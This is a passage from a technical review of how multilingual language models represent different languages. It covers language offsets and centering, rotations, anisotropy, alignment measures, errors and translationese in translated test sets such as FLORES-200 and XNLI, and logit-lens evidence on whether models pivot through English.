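Retrieval can work well without precise agreement in meaning. Libovický and colleagues also tested whether the similarity between an English sentence and its machine translation into German predicted how much correction the translation needed. With XLM-R, the correlation was 0.001 after centering and 0.19 after the linear map. The shared part of the hidden states was enough to find a translation among thousands of sentences, but it was nearly useless for judging the translation's quality.

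Centering also left some information about each sentence's language. A linear classifier recognised the language of 95.0% of sentences from XLM-R's hidden states before centering and 84.6% after it. If every language had exactly the same mean, a linear classifier trained on equally many sentences per language could not beat chance. The subtracted means were probably not exact for the test sentences, so part of the offset remained.

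In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) examined the offset in 88 of XLM-R's languages. They described each language by its mean and by the directions in which its hidden states vary most, typically 335 directions in a 768-dimensional space. They projected the hidden states at one layer onto these directions and measured how well XLM-R still predicted missing words.

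Predictions became only slightly worse when Chang and colleagues used a language's own mean and directions, but much worse when they used another language's. When they combined the other language's directions with the original language's mean, the damage in the middle layers was only moderate. The languages' representations therefore vary along similar directions around different means. In layers 6 to 11, the difference that remained between two languages was on average no larger than the effect of rotating one language's directions by five degrees.

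The offset also affects what the model predicts. Chang and colleagues took XLM-R's hidden states for text in one language and added the difference between that language's mean hidden state and a second language's. The model then predicted more words in the second language. When they also projected the hidden states onto the second language's subspace, the share of predicted tokens from that language rose from 10% to 47%. A multilingual model can thus use the offset to track which language to predict.

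This study provides less evidence about low-resource languages. Of the 88 languages, 52 are Indo-European and only two are African, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results may overstate how similar languages are. They also used ordinary web text rather than translations, and two languages can vary in the same directions even if the model puts "cat" in one language where it puts "dog" in the other.

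### Measuring the offset in current models

A language's mean depends on what the texts are about as well as on the language. If the only available text in a language is the Bible, subtracting its mean also removes what is typical of religious writing. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) avoids this by using the same texts in every language. At each layer, it defines the language vector as

$$r_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell - \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{k \in L} \bar{h}_k$$

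where $\bar{h}_\ell$ is the mean hidden state over all tokens in language $\ell$, and $L$ is the set of languages. The second term estimates the content common to all the translations, so $r_\ell$ should contain only what is specific to the language.

How much this correction matters depends on the model. In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that turn documents into vectors for multilingual search. For each language, they averaged the difference between the vectors of translated passages and those of the originals, then subtracted that average from the vectors of documents in that language. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, multilingual-e5-large improved from 0.633 to 0.737, while bge-m3 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B gained only 0.002 and 0.004. These models are trained specifically for search, so the figures do not carry over to ordinary language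 models, but they show that a low similarity score can come mostly from a constant shift between languages in one model and hardly at all in another.

### Centering 135 languages

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) tested centering in many more low-resource languages. It used a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The model's encoder turns the source text into hidden states, and a separate decoder generates the translation from them. Mathewson gave the encoder words for 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages.

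The main measure is a ratio of two average distances:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{distance between different concepts}}{\text{distance between words for the same concept in different languages}}$$

To compute the numerator, Mathewson first averages each concept's representation over all languages. A ratio near 1 means that the words for "water" in two languages are typically about as far apart as the averages for "water" and "night". Randomly reassigning the concepts within each language gave a ratio of 1.01.

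With single words as input, the ratio was 1.15, barely above chance. After Mathewson subtracted each language's mean, it rose to 2.46, because the offsets between languages had obscured concepts that were already represented. The ratio reached 2.60 for pairs of languages with different scripts, so shared spellings cannot explain the result.

Subtracting the same mean for all 135 languages alone raised the ratio to 1.76. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from removing a component that all the hidden states share, rather than from removing differences between languages.

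Mathewson also divided the total variation among the hidden states into three parts. The concept accounted for 44.7%, the language for 25.7%, and the remaining 29.6% was specific to a word in a particular language. Centering removes the language part but leaves the word-specific part, which is larger.

The size of the offset also depends on the input. When Mathewson placed each word in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", the word's language accounted for only 3.8% of the variation, while the part specific to individual words barely changed, at 31.8%. Centering raised the ratio only from 2.25 to 2.69, because the English context had already brought the languages together.

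Mathewson did not calculate the ratio separately for high- and low-resource languages, but three other results compare 40 high-resource languages with 95 lower-resource ones. The first is the average cosine distance from a language to all the others, which was 0.24 for the high-resource group and 0.30 for the lower-resource group. The difference could simply mean that lower-resource languages have larger offsets.

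The second result shows that the offset is not the whole explanation. Mathewson subtracted the hidden state of one word from that of another in the same language, for example "man" from "woman", which cancels the offset the two words share. The resulting difference had an average cosine of 0.89 with the average difference over all languages for the high-resource group, and 0.80 for the rest. Lower-resource languages therefore match the common pattern less well even without their offsets. In the third result, colour words in lower-resource languages were also further from the average position of each colour (2.05, against 1.42 for the high-resource group).

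Mathewson gives an approximate formula that helps interpret the cosines. If the true difference between two concepts has length $D$ and the unrelated remainder has length $\sigma$, the expected cosine is

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

A cosine of 0.89 means the remainder is about half as long as the true difference, and a cosine of 0.80 means it is three quarters as long. These values are more consistent with a language the model represents weakly than with one it does not represent at all. One cannot tell from the formula whether lower-resource languages have a smaller concept part or a larger remainder.

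The gap may have other causes. The tokenizer may split words from lower-resource languages into more pieces, and Mathewson found that nouns split into more pieces match less well across languages. The word lists for these languages may also contain more mistakes. A translation model is trained directly to match languages, so an ordinary language model could show a larger gap.

### What centering cannot repair

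Centering cannot restore a missing distinction, and it also cannot undo a rotation. Suppose a fourth language in the worked example has "cat" at (2, 5) and "dog" at (0, 3). Its mean is (1, 4), so centering gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both are at right angles to the English vectors, so the cosine is 0. The two words are as far apart as in English, but in a different direction.

Given enough translated sentences, an experimenter can find the rotation that fits best. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) sets out the standard method. The centered hidden states of one language form the rows of a matrix $A$, and those of their English translations form the rows of $B$. The task is to find

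$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \|AR - B\|_F$$

The condition $R^\top R = I$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. The singular value decomposition $A^\top B = U \Sigma V^\top$ gives the solution $R = UV^\top$.

Rotations can reveal much of the structure that models share. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares an English model and a French model that were trained separately. Comparing their hidden states directly found the right translation for 0.2% of 1,173 test sentences, but comparing them after a single rotation found it for 88.7%. The two models had learned to arrange sentences in much the same way, although nothing in their training had made them use the same directions.

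This result also shows why matching sentences after a rotation is weak evidence of a shared concept space. Most sentences match between these two models, even though the models share no parameters. In addition, the later layers of a multilingual model cannot use a rotation that the experimenter adds afterwards.

For vectors of length 4,096, an offset has 4,096 numbers to estimate, while a rotation has more than eight million. A rotation fitted to few translated sentences can fit accidental patterns, so researchers must test it on sentences they didn't use to fit it, which is hardest for the languages with the least translated text.

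Centering also does not fix a weak concept part. Suppose the centered vector for English "cat" is (1, −1), and the vector for "cat" in another language has the same concept part plus an unrelated remainder of (0.3, 0.3). The cosine between them is still 0.96. If the second vector's concept part has only a tenth of its normal strength, (0.1, −0.1), the same remainder reduces the cosine to 0.32. Without any remainder the cosine would be 1, since cosine similarity ignores length. The drop therefore depends on how strong the concept part is relative to the rest of the hidden state.

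### Why unrelated texts look similar

The component that all hidden states share, which accounted for nearly half of the improvement in Mathewson's ratio, is also a major cause of crowding (anisotropy). If each hidden state is the sum of a common vector $m$ and an individual part $r$, and the individual parts of two texts are unrelated, their cosine is roughly

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \|r\|^2}$$

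When the common vector is three times as long as the individual parts, two unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.9. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that pairs of unrelated questions had an average cosine above 0.90 in several Qwen models.

That paper subtracts this baseline, $\mu$, and then divides by $1 - \mu$, the largest score possible after the subtraction. The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose translations into one language have a cosine of 0.93 with English, and mismatched sentences have 0.90. In another language, the figures are 0.85 and 0.50. The first language has the higher raw score but the lower corrected score, 0.3 compared with 0.7.

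### Crowding in languages with less text

Such reversals matter in practice if crowding varies with the amount of training text. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) tested whether it does in 30 languages and nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MADLAD-400, a public web corpus, to estimate the amount of text in each language. The languages range from English and Spanish, with more than 200 billion characters each, to Wolof and Ewe, with fewer than 100 million each.

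Two measures were computed within a single language. One is the average cosine similarity between 1,000 random pairs of tokens. The other, IsoScore, measures how evenly the hidden states vary across all dimensions, with 1 meaning perfectly even variation. Unlike the average cosine similarity, IsoScore does not change when the same vector is added to every hidden state.

The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the amount of text, for the largest model in each family. A negative correlation for cosine means tokens are more crowded in languages with less text. A positive correlation for IsoScore means languages with less text use the dimensions less evenly.

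| Model | Cosine, middle layer | Cosine, final layer | IsoScore, middle layer | IsoScore, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.93 | −0.95 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.89 | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.71 | −0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Meyer and Buys found the most consistent pattern in the final layer, the only place where both measures indicated more crowding for languages with less text in all nine models. The pattern is weaker in Gemma, which has the best multilingual abilities of the three model families. Gemma 3 12B's correlations in the final layer are 0.25, which could easily be due to chance with only 30 languages. A quarter of the way through the Gemma models, the cosine pattern is reversed, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.80.

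Amharic is the other exception. Its values differ markedly from those of languages with similar amounts of text. Meyer and Buys attribute this to its script. All the other languages use Latin letters, and Amharic has no tokens in common with them. The overall pattern remains when Meyer and Buys leave Amharic out.

In this sample, the amount of text is hard to separate from other differences between the languages. The 13 languages with the most text are Turkish and 12 European languages, and the other 17 are all spoken in Africa. Word structure and tokenization could therefore contribute to the correlations.

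Crowding by itself also does not show that a language is poorly aligned with English. In the worked example, "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0 in English and 0.83 in the second language, only because of the offset. The same thing may happen in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, where languages with less text have much higher cosines but not clearly worse IsoScores. Larger offsets would produce this combination, but so would weaker differences between words that still have the normal shape. In the final layer, the IsoScores suggest that something other than an offset is also involved.

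Raw cosines with English can't be compared across languages when sentence vectors are more crowded in some languages than in others, whatever the cause. If the mean vectors of English and Swahili point in similar directions, more crowding in Swahili raises the cosine between any Swahili sentence and any English one. If the means point in very different directions, more crowding lowers the cosine, even for correct translations. A low-resource language can therefore appear better or worse aligned with English than it is.

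Meyer and Buys also tested whether reducing the crowding helps. They continued training each model on text in one of ten African languages, with and without a penalty for high cosines in the final layer. In Qwen3 8B, ordinary further training lowered the average cosine by 0.004, and training with the penalty lowered it by 0.691, but average accuracy on tests of inference, knowledge and arithmetic rose only from 25.2% to 25.3%. In Gemma 3 4B, the penalty raised accuracy from 25.9% to 26.3%, and in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer it did not help. Crowding in the final layer therefore seems to be more a symptom of scarce data than a major cause of poor results.

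### Why different measures disagree

Anisotropy affects some measures more than others. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, applied four measures to 21 models from five families. They then trained each model on five tasks in English and tested it in up to nine other languages. A model whose languages share more of their representations should transfer more of what it learns in English to the other languages.

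| Measure | What it compares | Rank correlation with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | the languages of the nearest tokens | 0.90 |
| ANC | how each dimension responds to translated sentences | 0.84 |
| GMM dominance | how often a token fits another language's distribution better than its own | 0.52 |
| CKA | how sentences are arranged in each language | 0.14 |

Interlingual local overlap (ILO) measures how mixed the languages are among each token's five nearest neighbours, which can come from any language. It combines how often these neighbours come from another language with how many languages they come from. It is 0 if the languages are completely separate and 1 if they are fully mixed.

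The measures can disagree widely, as they do for XGLM 4.5B, a multilingual model from Meta. GMM dominance is 0.03 for both XGLM and OPT 6.7B, a model trained almost entirely on English, but ILO is 0.44 for XGLM and 0.15 for OPT. The transfer results support ILO, averaging 0.55 for XGLM and 0.41 for OPT.

GMM dominance fails because it first discards all but the directions that account for 98% of the variation. In BLOOM 7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, just two directions reach that threshold in the layers with the highest scores. Holmström and colleagues found that classifiers trained to recognise the language from these two directions did no better than chance, while classifiers using the discarded directions were right 96 to 99% of the time. A high score therefore meant only that the two dominant directions contained no information about the language. In XGLM, the variation is spread over thousands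 of directions, and the method detects no sharing at all.

Holmström and colleagues suggest that the common direction also inflates CKA. This cannot be the full explanation, because CKA subtracts each language's mean before comparing the sentences. A few directions with very large variation could still determine most of the score. CKA is also biased upward when samples are small, which may contribute here because the study used 1,012 sentences. Either effect would help explain why all 21 models scored between 0.58 and 0.73.

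Anisotropy does not necessarily make a model worse. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 transferred best, even though the average cosine similarity between random hidden states in their most shared layers was 0.99.

ILO was the only one of the four measures whose link to transfer held up in every check, including a comparison among models of the same family. Without the OPT models, its correlation with transfer falls to 0.78, still the highest of the four. But the 21 models come from only five families, and good training data could improve both ILO and transfer without one causing the other.

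It is also unclear whether ILO works for low-resource languages. The ten languages in the comparison, including English, Chinese, Arabic and Turkish, all have comparatively large amounts of text, and Holmström and colleagues say that reliability for rarer languages remains untested. ILO does not measure whether neighbouring tokens have the same meaning, so two languages that a model has barely learned could mix without sharing any concepts. ILO could also understate alignment. Holmström and colleagues subtracted a single mean for all languages, which hardly changed the scores but left the offsets between languages in place. A language with a large offset could therefore get a low ILO even if subtracting its own mean would reveal a perfect match.

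## How the quality of translated test sentences affects the results

A similarity score is meaningful only if the two sentences mean the same thing. When a translator makes a mistake, even a model that knows both languages perfectly will have different hidden states for the two sentences, and the language's score will be too low. Most of the similarity results so far use a single set of translations, FLORES-200. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of scoring alignment in 44 languages, and computed 26 of them on the same 997 FLORES-200 sentences. The other used Belebele, whose passages also come from FLORES-200.

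### How Meta built and checked FLORES-200

*No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes how Meta's researchers produced their translated test sentences. They took 3,001 sentences from 842 English web articles, about a third each from Wikinews, Wikijunior (children's books) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). Professional translators, all native speakers of the target language, translated every sentence. Independent reviewers then checked a sample of 20%, and a language could be included once its sample scored at least 90% for quality. Of the 73 languages with published statistics, ten needed retranslation. Meta released two sets, of 997 and 1,012 sentences, and kept the rest hidden.

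For many languages, Meta struggled to find reviewers who met its requirements, so it accepted people with a general degree in languages, or with no degree but long commercial experience. Even so, *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), which describes the earlier version, reports that all 101 languages passed the 90% threshold and names Zulu as a low-resource language that scored well.

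For four regional varieties of Arabic, translators adapted the Standard Arabic version instead of translating directly from English. Users have since complained that the sentences for several Arabic varieties are nearly identical to Standard Arabic, and that the Cantonese set contains Mandarin. An alignment score for one of these varieties may therefore reflect how well the model aligns Standard Arabic or Mandarin instead.

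### Errors that native speakers found later

In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues had native speakers review and correct the dataset's public sentences in Hausa, Northern Sotho, Tsonga and Zulu. In *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), Taguchi, Mai and colleagues asked one native speaker per language to assess the first 50 sentences in Asante Twi, Japanese, South Azerbaijani and Jinghpaw.

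| Language | Sentences reviewed | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa, first set | 997 | 63.4% |
| Hausa, second set | 1,012 | 6.9% |
| Northern Sotho | 2,009 | 6.4% |
| Tsonga | 1,012 | 8.2% |
| Zulu | 2,009 | 20.7% |
| Japanese | 50 | 32% |
| Asante Twi | 50 | 46% |
| South Azerbaijani | 50 | 76% |
| Jinghpaw | 50 | 98% |

The two figures for Hausa show how much an error rate can depend on the reviewer. Reviewers made about 19 edits per 100 words in the sentences they corrected in the first set, and 40 in those they corrected in the second. They may have corrected every small error in the first set but only the worst sentences in the second.

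Many of the errors leave the meaning intact. The Hausa text often uses plain letters where the standard alphabet requires hooked ones such as *ɗ*. In South Azerbaijani, 29 of the 50 sentences had spelling errors, and the annotator reported a recurring problem with an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. Such errors can change how a tokenizer splits a word.

Other translation errors change the meaning of the sentence. The Hausa translator turned the organisation Planned Parenthood into "planned parents". Some wrong word choices in Hausa matched the output of Google Translate, so Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that part of the text was machine-translated. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up, but in the Jinghpaw version, someone tells people to move sideways and organise the houses blocking the way.

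Taguchi and colleagues count 13 such critical errors among the 50 Jinghpaw sentences, compared with four in Japanese, one in South Azerbaijani and none in Asante Twi. So critical errors don't simply become more common as a language's resources shrink, though 50 sentences and one annotator per language give only a rough estimate. Some English sentences are also hard for anyone to translate. The Jinghpaw annotator knew of no accepted word for a pit stop in motor racing, or for spring, a season the region's climate does not have.

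### Did the labels survive translation?

*Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi, 2024) tests whether the translations in XNLI, a widely used benchmark, preserve meaning. Each item has two sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Professional translators translated the items from English, and each translation kept the English label. If a translation preserves the meaning, a native speaker should usually choose the same label.

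Agrawal and colleagues had native speakers relabel 200 XNLI items in each of three languages. The new labels matched the originals for 90.5% of the English items, 66.5% of the Hindi ones and 60% of the Urdu ones. In one Urdu item, "a pretty scary day" had been translated as a beautiful day. When Google Translate replaced the human translations, agreement rose to 80% for Hindi and 71% for Urdu, so much of the loss came from the human translations. For French, the XNLI paper had reported almost no loss, with 83% agreement compared with 85% for English.

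These errors also make models appear less capable. Agrawal and colleagues trained XLM-R on the English version of the task and tested it on both kinds of translation. Its accuracy in English was 89.3%.

| Language | Human translation | Google Translate | Gap to English, human | Gap to English, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 83.5% | 85.3% | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Chinese | 79.4% | 84.3% | 9.9 | 5.0 |
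| Hindi | 77.2% | 82.1% | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| Urdu | 74.0% | 81.8% | 15.3 | 7.5 |
| Swahili | 72.7% | 77.3% | 16.6 | 12.0 |

Using the machine translations removes about half of the Urdu gap but only about a quarter of the Swahili gap. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that translation errors affect low-resource languages most, and they report a much larger correction for Swahili, from 14.5 points to 3.8. But the model's input there was text that Google had translated into Swahili and back into English, so it didn't have to process any Swahili. When the test stays in the target language, Chinese gains as much as Hindi and slightly more than Swahili. The evidence that translation errors affect low-resource languages most is therefore strong for Urdu and weaker for Swahili, where nobody relabelled the items.

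### How far errors could lower an alignment score

Suppose a share $w$ of the translations have lost the original meaning entirely. Those pairs will score like shuffled pairs, with an average of $b$, while correct pairs average $s$. The measured advantage over shuffled pairs is then

$$(1-w)\,s + w\,b - b = (1-w)(s-b)$$

If the 13 critical errors in 50 Jinghpaw sentences are typical, $w$ is 0.26 and the measured advantage is about three quarters of the true advantage. This reduction would distort a ranking of languages, but it could not make a well-aligned language look unaligned.

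Retrieval scores should depend mainly on gross mistranslations and less on smaller errors. In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) put one controlled error, such as a wrong number or pronoun, into each of 1,850 Greek translations. They then measured the cosine similarity of the correct and altered versions to the English original, using models built for comparing sentences. The best of five such models gave the correct translation the higher score in 89.3% of cases. A single error therefore usually lowers similarity, but a sentence with one wrong number will probably still be closer to its source than to 99 unrelated sentences.

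Comparing models on the same sentences provides another check, since both models face the same translation errors. In Kargaran and colleagues' results for Zulu, Gemma 2 9B's retrieval score was 38 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B's. For at least 38% of the sentences, therefore, Gemma matched the translation and Llama did not, so poor translation cannot explain Llama's failures on those sentences. This check does not help with Yoruba or Wolof, where both models scored 20% or less.

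*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* offers indirect evidence about three other languages by comparing an English model with separate models for Swahili, Tagalog and Uzbek, all trained on comparable amounts of text. On FLORES-200, CKA in the middle layer was 0.55 to 0.59 higher for true translations than for shuffled ones. For English and Chinese, the difference in the last layer was 0.59. If the Swahili translations were much worse than the Chinese ones, the difference for Swahili should have been smaller than it was. For Amharic, the difference was only about 0.4, mainly because shuffled pairs scored 0.41.

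### Translationese may raise the score

Even a correct translation differs from text originally written in the language, and these differences are known as translationese. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) summarises research finding that human translations tend to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than original writing, and that they carry traces of the source language. Simple classifiers can recognise translated text and even identify its source language. Function words and pronouns are among the most useful clues.

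The Swahili sentences in FLORES-200 were translated from English, so they are likely to follow English phrasing more closely than sentences originally written in Swahili. Their topics also come from English-language sites. Both could make a model's hidden states for a Swahili sentence more similar to those for its English source. Measured alignment would then be higher than for ordinary Swahili text, whereas translation errors lower it.

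So far, the evidence for this effect is indirect. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) tested small multilingual models on pairs of Swedish phrasings, one containing translationese and the other a more natural alternative written by a human. The models strongly preferred the translationese, and did so more often when the prompt included the English source. *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts* (2022) identifies a direction in a space of word vectors that helps separate translated from original text. Translated text may therefore have its own systematic offset, much as a language does.

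Agrawal and colleagues measured how often the words to which a multilingual model gave high attention in an XNLI item corresponded to those in the English version. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each word contributes to the model's computation. The overlap in Urdu was 0.375 for human translations and 0.428 for machine translations, which are usually more literal. In Swahili it rose from 0.396 to 0.422, and in French from 0.594 to 0.611. The machine translations may also contain fewer errors, so the increases can't be attributed to literalness alone. They are small compared with the difference of about 0.2 between Urdu and French.

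Results on translated and natural text can move in opposite directions. Taguchi and colleagues further trained a 600-million-parameter version of Meta's translation model on Jinghpaw narratives, dictionary examples and filtered sentence pairs from the web. Its BLEU score from Jinghpaw into English rose from 2.3 to 12.9 on narratives and from 17.4 to 23.4 on dialogues. On FLORES+, whose Jinghpaw sentences are translations, the score fell from 12.8 to 6.9, so testing on FLORES+ alone would have suggested that the model had become worse at Jinghpaw. Some of the gain on narratives comes from training on the same collection, but the dialogues come from a separate textbook.

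### Collecting text without a source sentence

The ideal test would pair a sentence originally written in English with one originally written in Swahili that has exactly the same meaning, but *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) points out that at least one side of a parallel pair is always a translation. Church (2025), in *Comparable Corpora*, recommends collections of original texts on similar topics instead. These collections avoid translationese, but they lack the matching sentences needed to compute retrieval scores or CKA.

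Kuwanto, Urua and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Translationese in Low-resource Languages*, tried a compromise using storyboards, series of pictures that tell a story. They worked with 486 English sentences describing the pictures and four native speakers each of Hausa, Ibibio, Swahili and Yoruba. Two speakers of each language translated the sentences. The other two read the English story, waited about an hour, and described the pictures in their own language without seeing the English again.

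Annotators preferred the picture descriptions for fluency and the translations for accuracy, though they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.27 for accuracy and 0.16 for fluency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Describing pictures therefore removes some of the English influence, but the meanings match less exactly. If the descriptions were less similar to English inside a model, either change could be the cause.

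Another approach is to write the original test sentences in languages other than English. Linguists did this for the test set introduced in *BOUQuET* (Omnilingual MT Team, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). According to *Omnilingual MT* (2026), they wrote in eight such languages and supplied English translations and notes on context. The sentences also cover subject areas missing from FLORES-200. For most low-resource languages, however, the BOUQuET text is still a translation.

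The closest existing test of whether the sentences' original language matters comes from *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, which reports average last-layer CKA for 36 pairs of high-resource languages on FLORES-200 and BOUQuET. Translations scored 0.78 on FLORES-200 and 0.76 on BOUQuET, while shuffled pairs scored 0.17 and 0.18. Text of English origin thus gave hardly any advantage. But each language had its own model, and the comparison on BOUQuET included no low-resource languages.

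### A test with corrected sentences

No published study appears to have measured hidden-state similarity in a low-resource language before and after correcting the translations. Such a test could use the corrections that Abdulmumin and colleagues released for 702 Hausa and 416 Zulu sentences. An experimenter would run the English sentence, the original translation and the corrected one through the same model, then compare each translation with the English at the same layer. For retrieval, the other candidate sentences would have to stay the same. Any increase in the score after correction would show how much the errors had lowered it.

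Corrections that change names could bias the comparison. The corrected Hausa sentence contains the words "Planned Parenthood" in English, so it shares more tokens with the source and could match it better even if the model captured none of the sentence's other meaning. The experimenter should therefore report separate results for sentences in which the correction did not change the names.

Measuring how often a model matches two independent translations of the same sentence would give an approximate ceiling for its cross-lingual score, because even good translators choose different words. Suppose a model matches 66% of Hausa sentences with their English originals but 90% with a second Hausa translation. Differences in wording would then explain little of the model's failure to match the other 34% with English. If the model also matched the two Hausa versions poorly, either the model or the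 translations could be at fault, and bilingual readers would have to check whether the two versions mean the same thing. The ceiling may be somewhat too high, since two translations into the same language share words that the English sentence lacks.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) used two independent German translations of the same English text to test measures of how well models predict each language. These measures use probabilities instead of hidden states. English ranked ahead of German on total sentence probability with either translation, but the ranking could change with the translation when measures were averaged per token. Rankings were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and stabilized at around 500. Hidden states may require a different number of sentences, but Kargaran and colleagues calculated their retrieval scores from only 100 per language.

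Testing the effect of translationese requires texts that differ in naturalness but not in accuracy. The storyboard collection contains translations and picture descriptions of the same scenes, and its annotators could mark both as equally accurate. Using only the pairs marked this way, and comparing their hidden states with those of the English text, would come close to isolating the effect. But Kuwanto and colleagues had annotators rate only 100 samples, so a reliable result would need many more ratings.

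## Decoding middle layers into words

The logit lens needs only one text, whereas similarity scores need accurate translations to compare. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and gives the words the model would predict if the remaining layers were skipped. Researchers have used it mainly to find out whether models represent an answer in English before producing it in another language. It could also indicate whether a Swahili prompt leads to the same concept as an English one, but several of its weaknesses are worst in low-resource languages like Swahili.

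### How the logit lens works

The output layer normally receives only the final hidden state. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, however, so an experimenter can feed it an earlier one instead. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020. If $h$ is the hidden state at the chosen layer and the rows of $U$ are the output vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary, the lens computes

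$$z = U\,\text{norm}(h), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output layer, $z_t$ is the score (logit) of token $t$, and $p_t$ is its probability.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens: English *water*, Spanish *agua*, and *ma*, the first piece of Swahili *maji*. If their logits at a middle layer are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An experimenter would record English as the dominant language at this layer.

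The exponential in the softmax turns a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability. If *water* had a logit of 4 and the other two words had logits of 2 and 0, its probability would be 0.87. A high probability for an English word therefore doesn't mean that the hidden state is unrelated to the Spanish or Swahili word.

A hidden state can also contain information that the lens doesn't show. Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that the hidden state is (1, 0, 5) and the output vectors are (2, 0, 0) for *water*, (1, 1, 0) for *agua* and (0, 2, 0) for *ma*. The logits are again 2, 1 and 0. The 5 doesn't affect them, but later layers can use it. If it encodes "answer in Swahili", they might change the state to (0, 2, 5), which gives logits of 0, 2 and 4 and makes *ma* the top word. The lens would then show English followed by Swahili, although the model never picked the English word and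 translated it.

### Llama 2 and the English pivot

The claim that models pivot through English comes from Wendler and colleagues, who based their three-stage account of Llama 2 largely on the logit lens. They needed prompts with one obvious next word that belonged to one identifiable language, so they designed three tasks. In the translation task, the model sees four words with their translations and translates a fifth. The repetition task has the same format, but the model only repeats the word. In the cloze task, the model fills in the missing word of a short description, such as "flower" for something that grows in gardens and that people give as a gift.

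Wendler and colleagues started from 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They added German, French and Russian versions, leaving out words that begin with the same token as the English one. Many of these words have several tokens, so they summed the probabilities of every token that could begin the word.

The three stages appeared in the Chinese translation and cloze tasks at all three model sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). In the first stage, the predictions were close to random, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. The other languages followed the same pattern, and the probability of the English word rose before that of the word in the output language. The one exception was repetition in Chinese, where the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

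Wendler and colleagues measured how strongly Llama 2's hidden states point towards the output vectors, relative to how strongly those vectors point towards each other. In the largest model, this "token energy" stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of a middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that hardly affect the next word, like the third number in the example above. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model works with concepts rather than translating everything into English, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because about 90% of the training text was English.

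### English or several languages

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, attribute a larger role to English. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and decoded the layers to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya-23 35B, which has the most multilingual training of the four. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words. In a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in Llama's layers, but English equivalents of *du* and *le* did not.

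Schut and colleagues also tested whether English directions affect what a model writes. For a topic such as animals, they computed a steering vector from sentences in one language and added it to the hidden states while the model wrote in another. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the output language. They argue that in a universal space, the source language should make little difference. However, a model that is strongest in English may produce the cleanest vector for "animal" from English sentences even if it represents the concept independently of language.

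Another of their results fits the idea that the model shares concepts across languages and represents the language separately. They blended the hidden states for the same fact, such as the capital of Canada, in two languages. The model answered about as accurately as it did in the two languages separately, and blending mainly changed the language of the answer.

If English dominates because of the training data, models trained on other data should have other intermediate languages. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this with three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama 2; Swallow, a version of Llama 2 trained further, mostly on Japanese; and LLM-jp, trained from the start on equal amounts of Japanese and English. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 with Llama 3.1 8B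 and a Chinese adaptation of Llama 2.

| Model | Training text | Languages decoded from the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 90% English | English |
| Swallow 13B | Llama 2, then 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp 13B | half English, half Japanese | mainly Japanese when the answer is Japanese |
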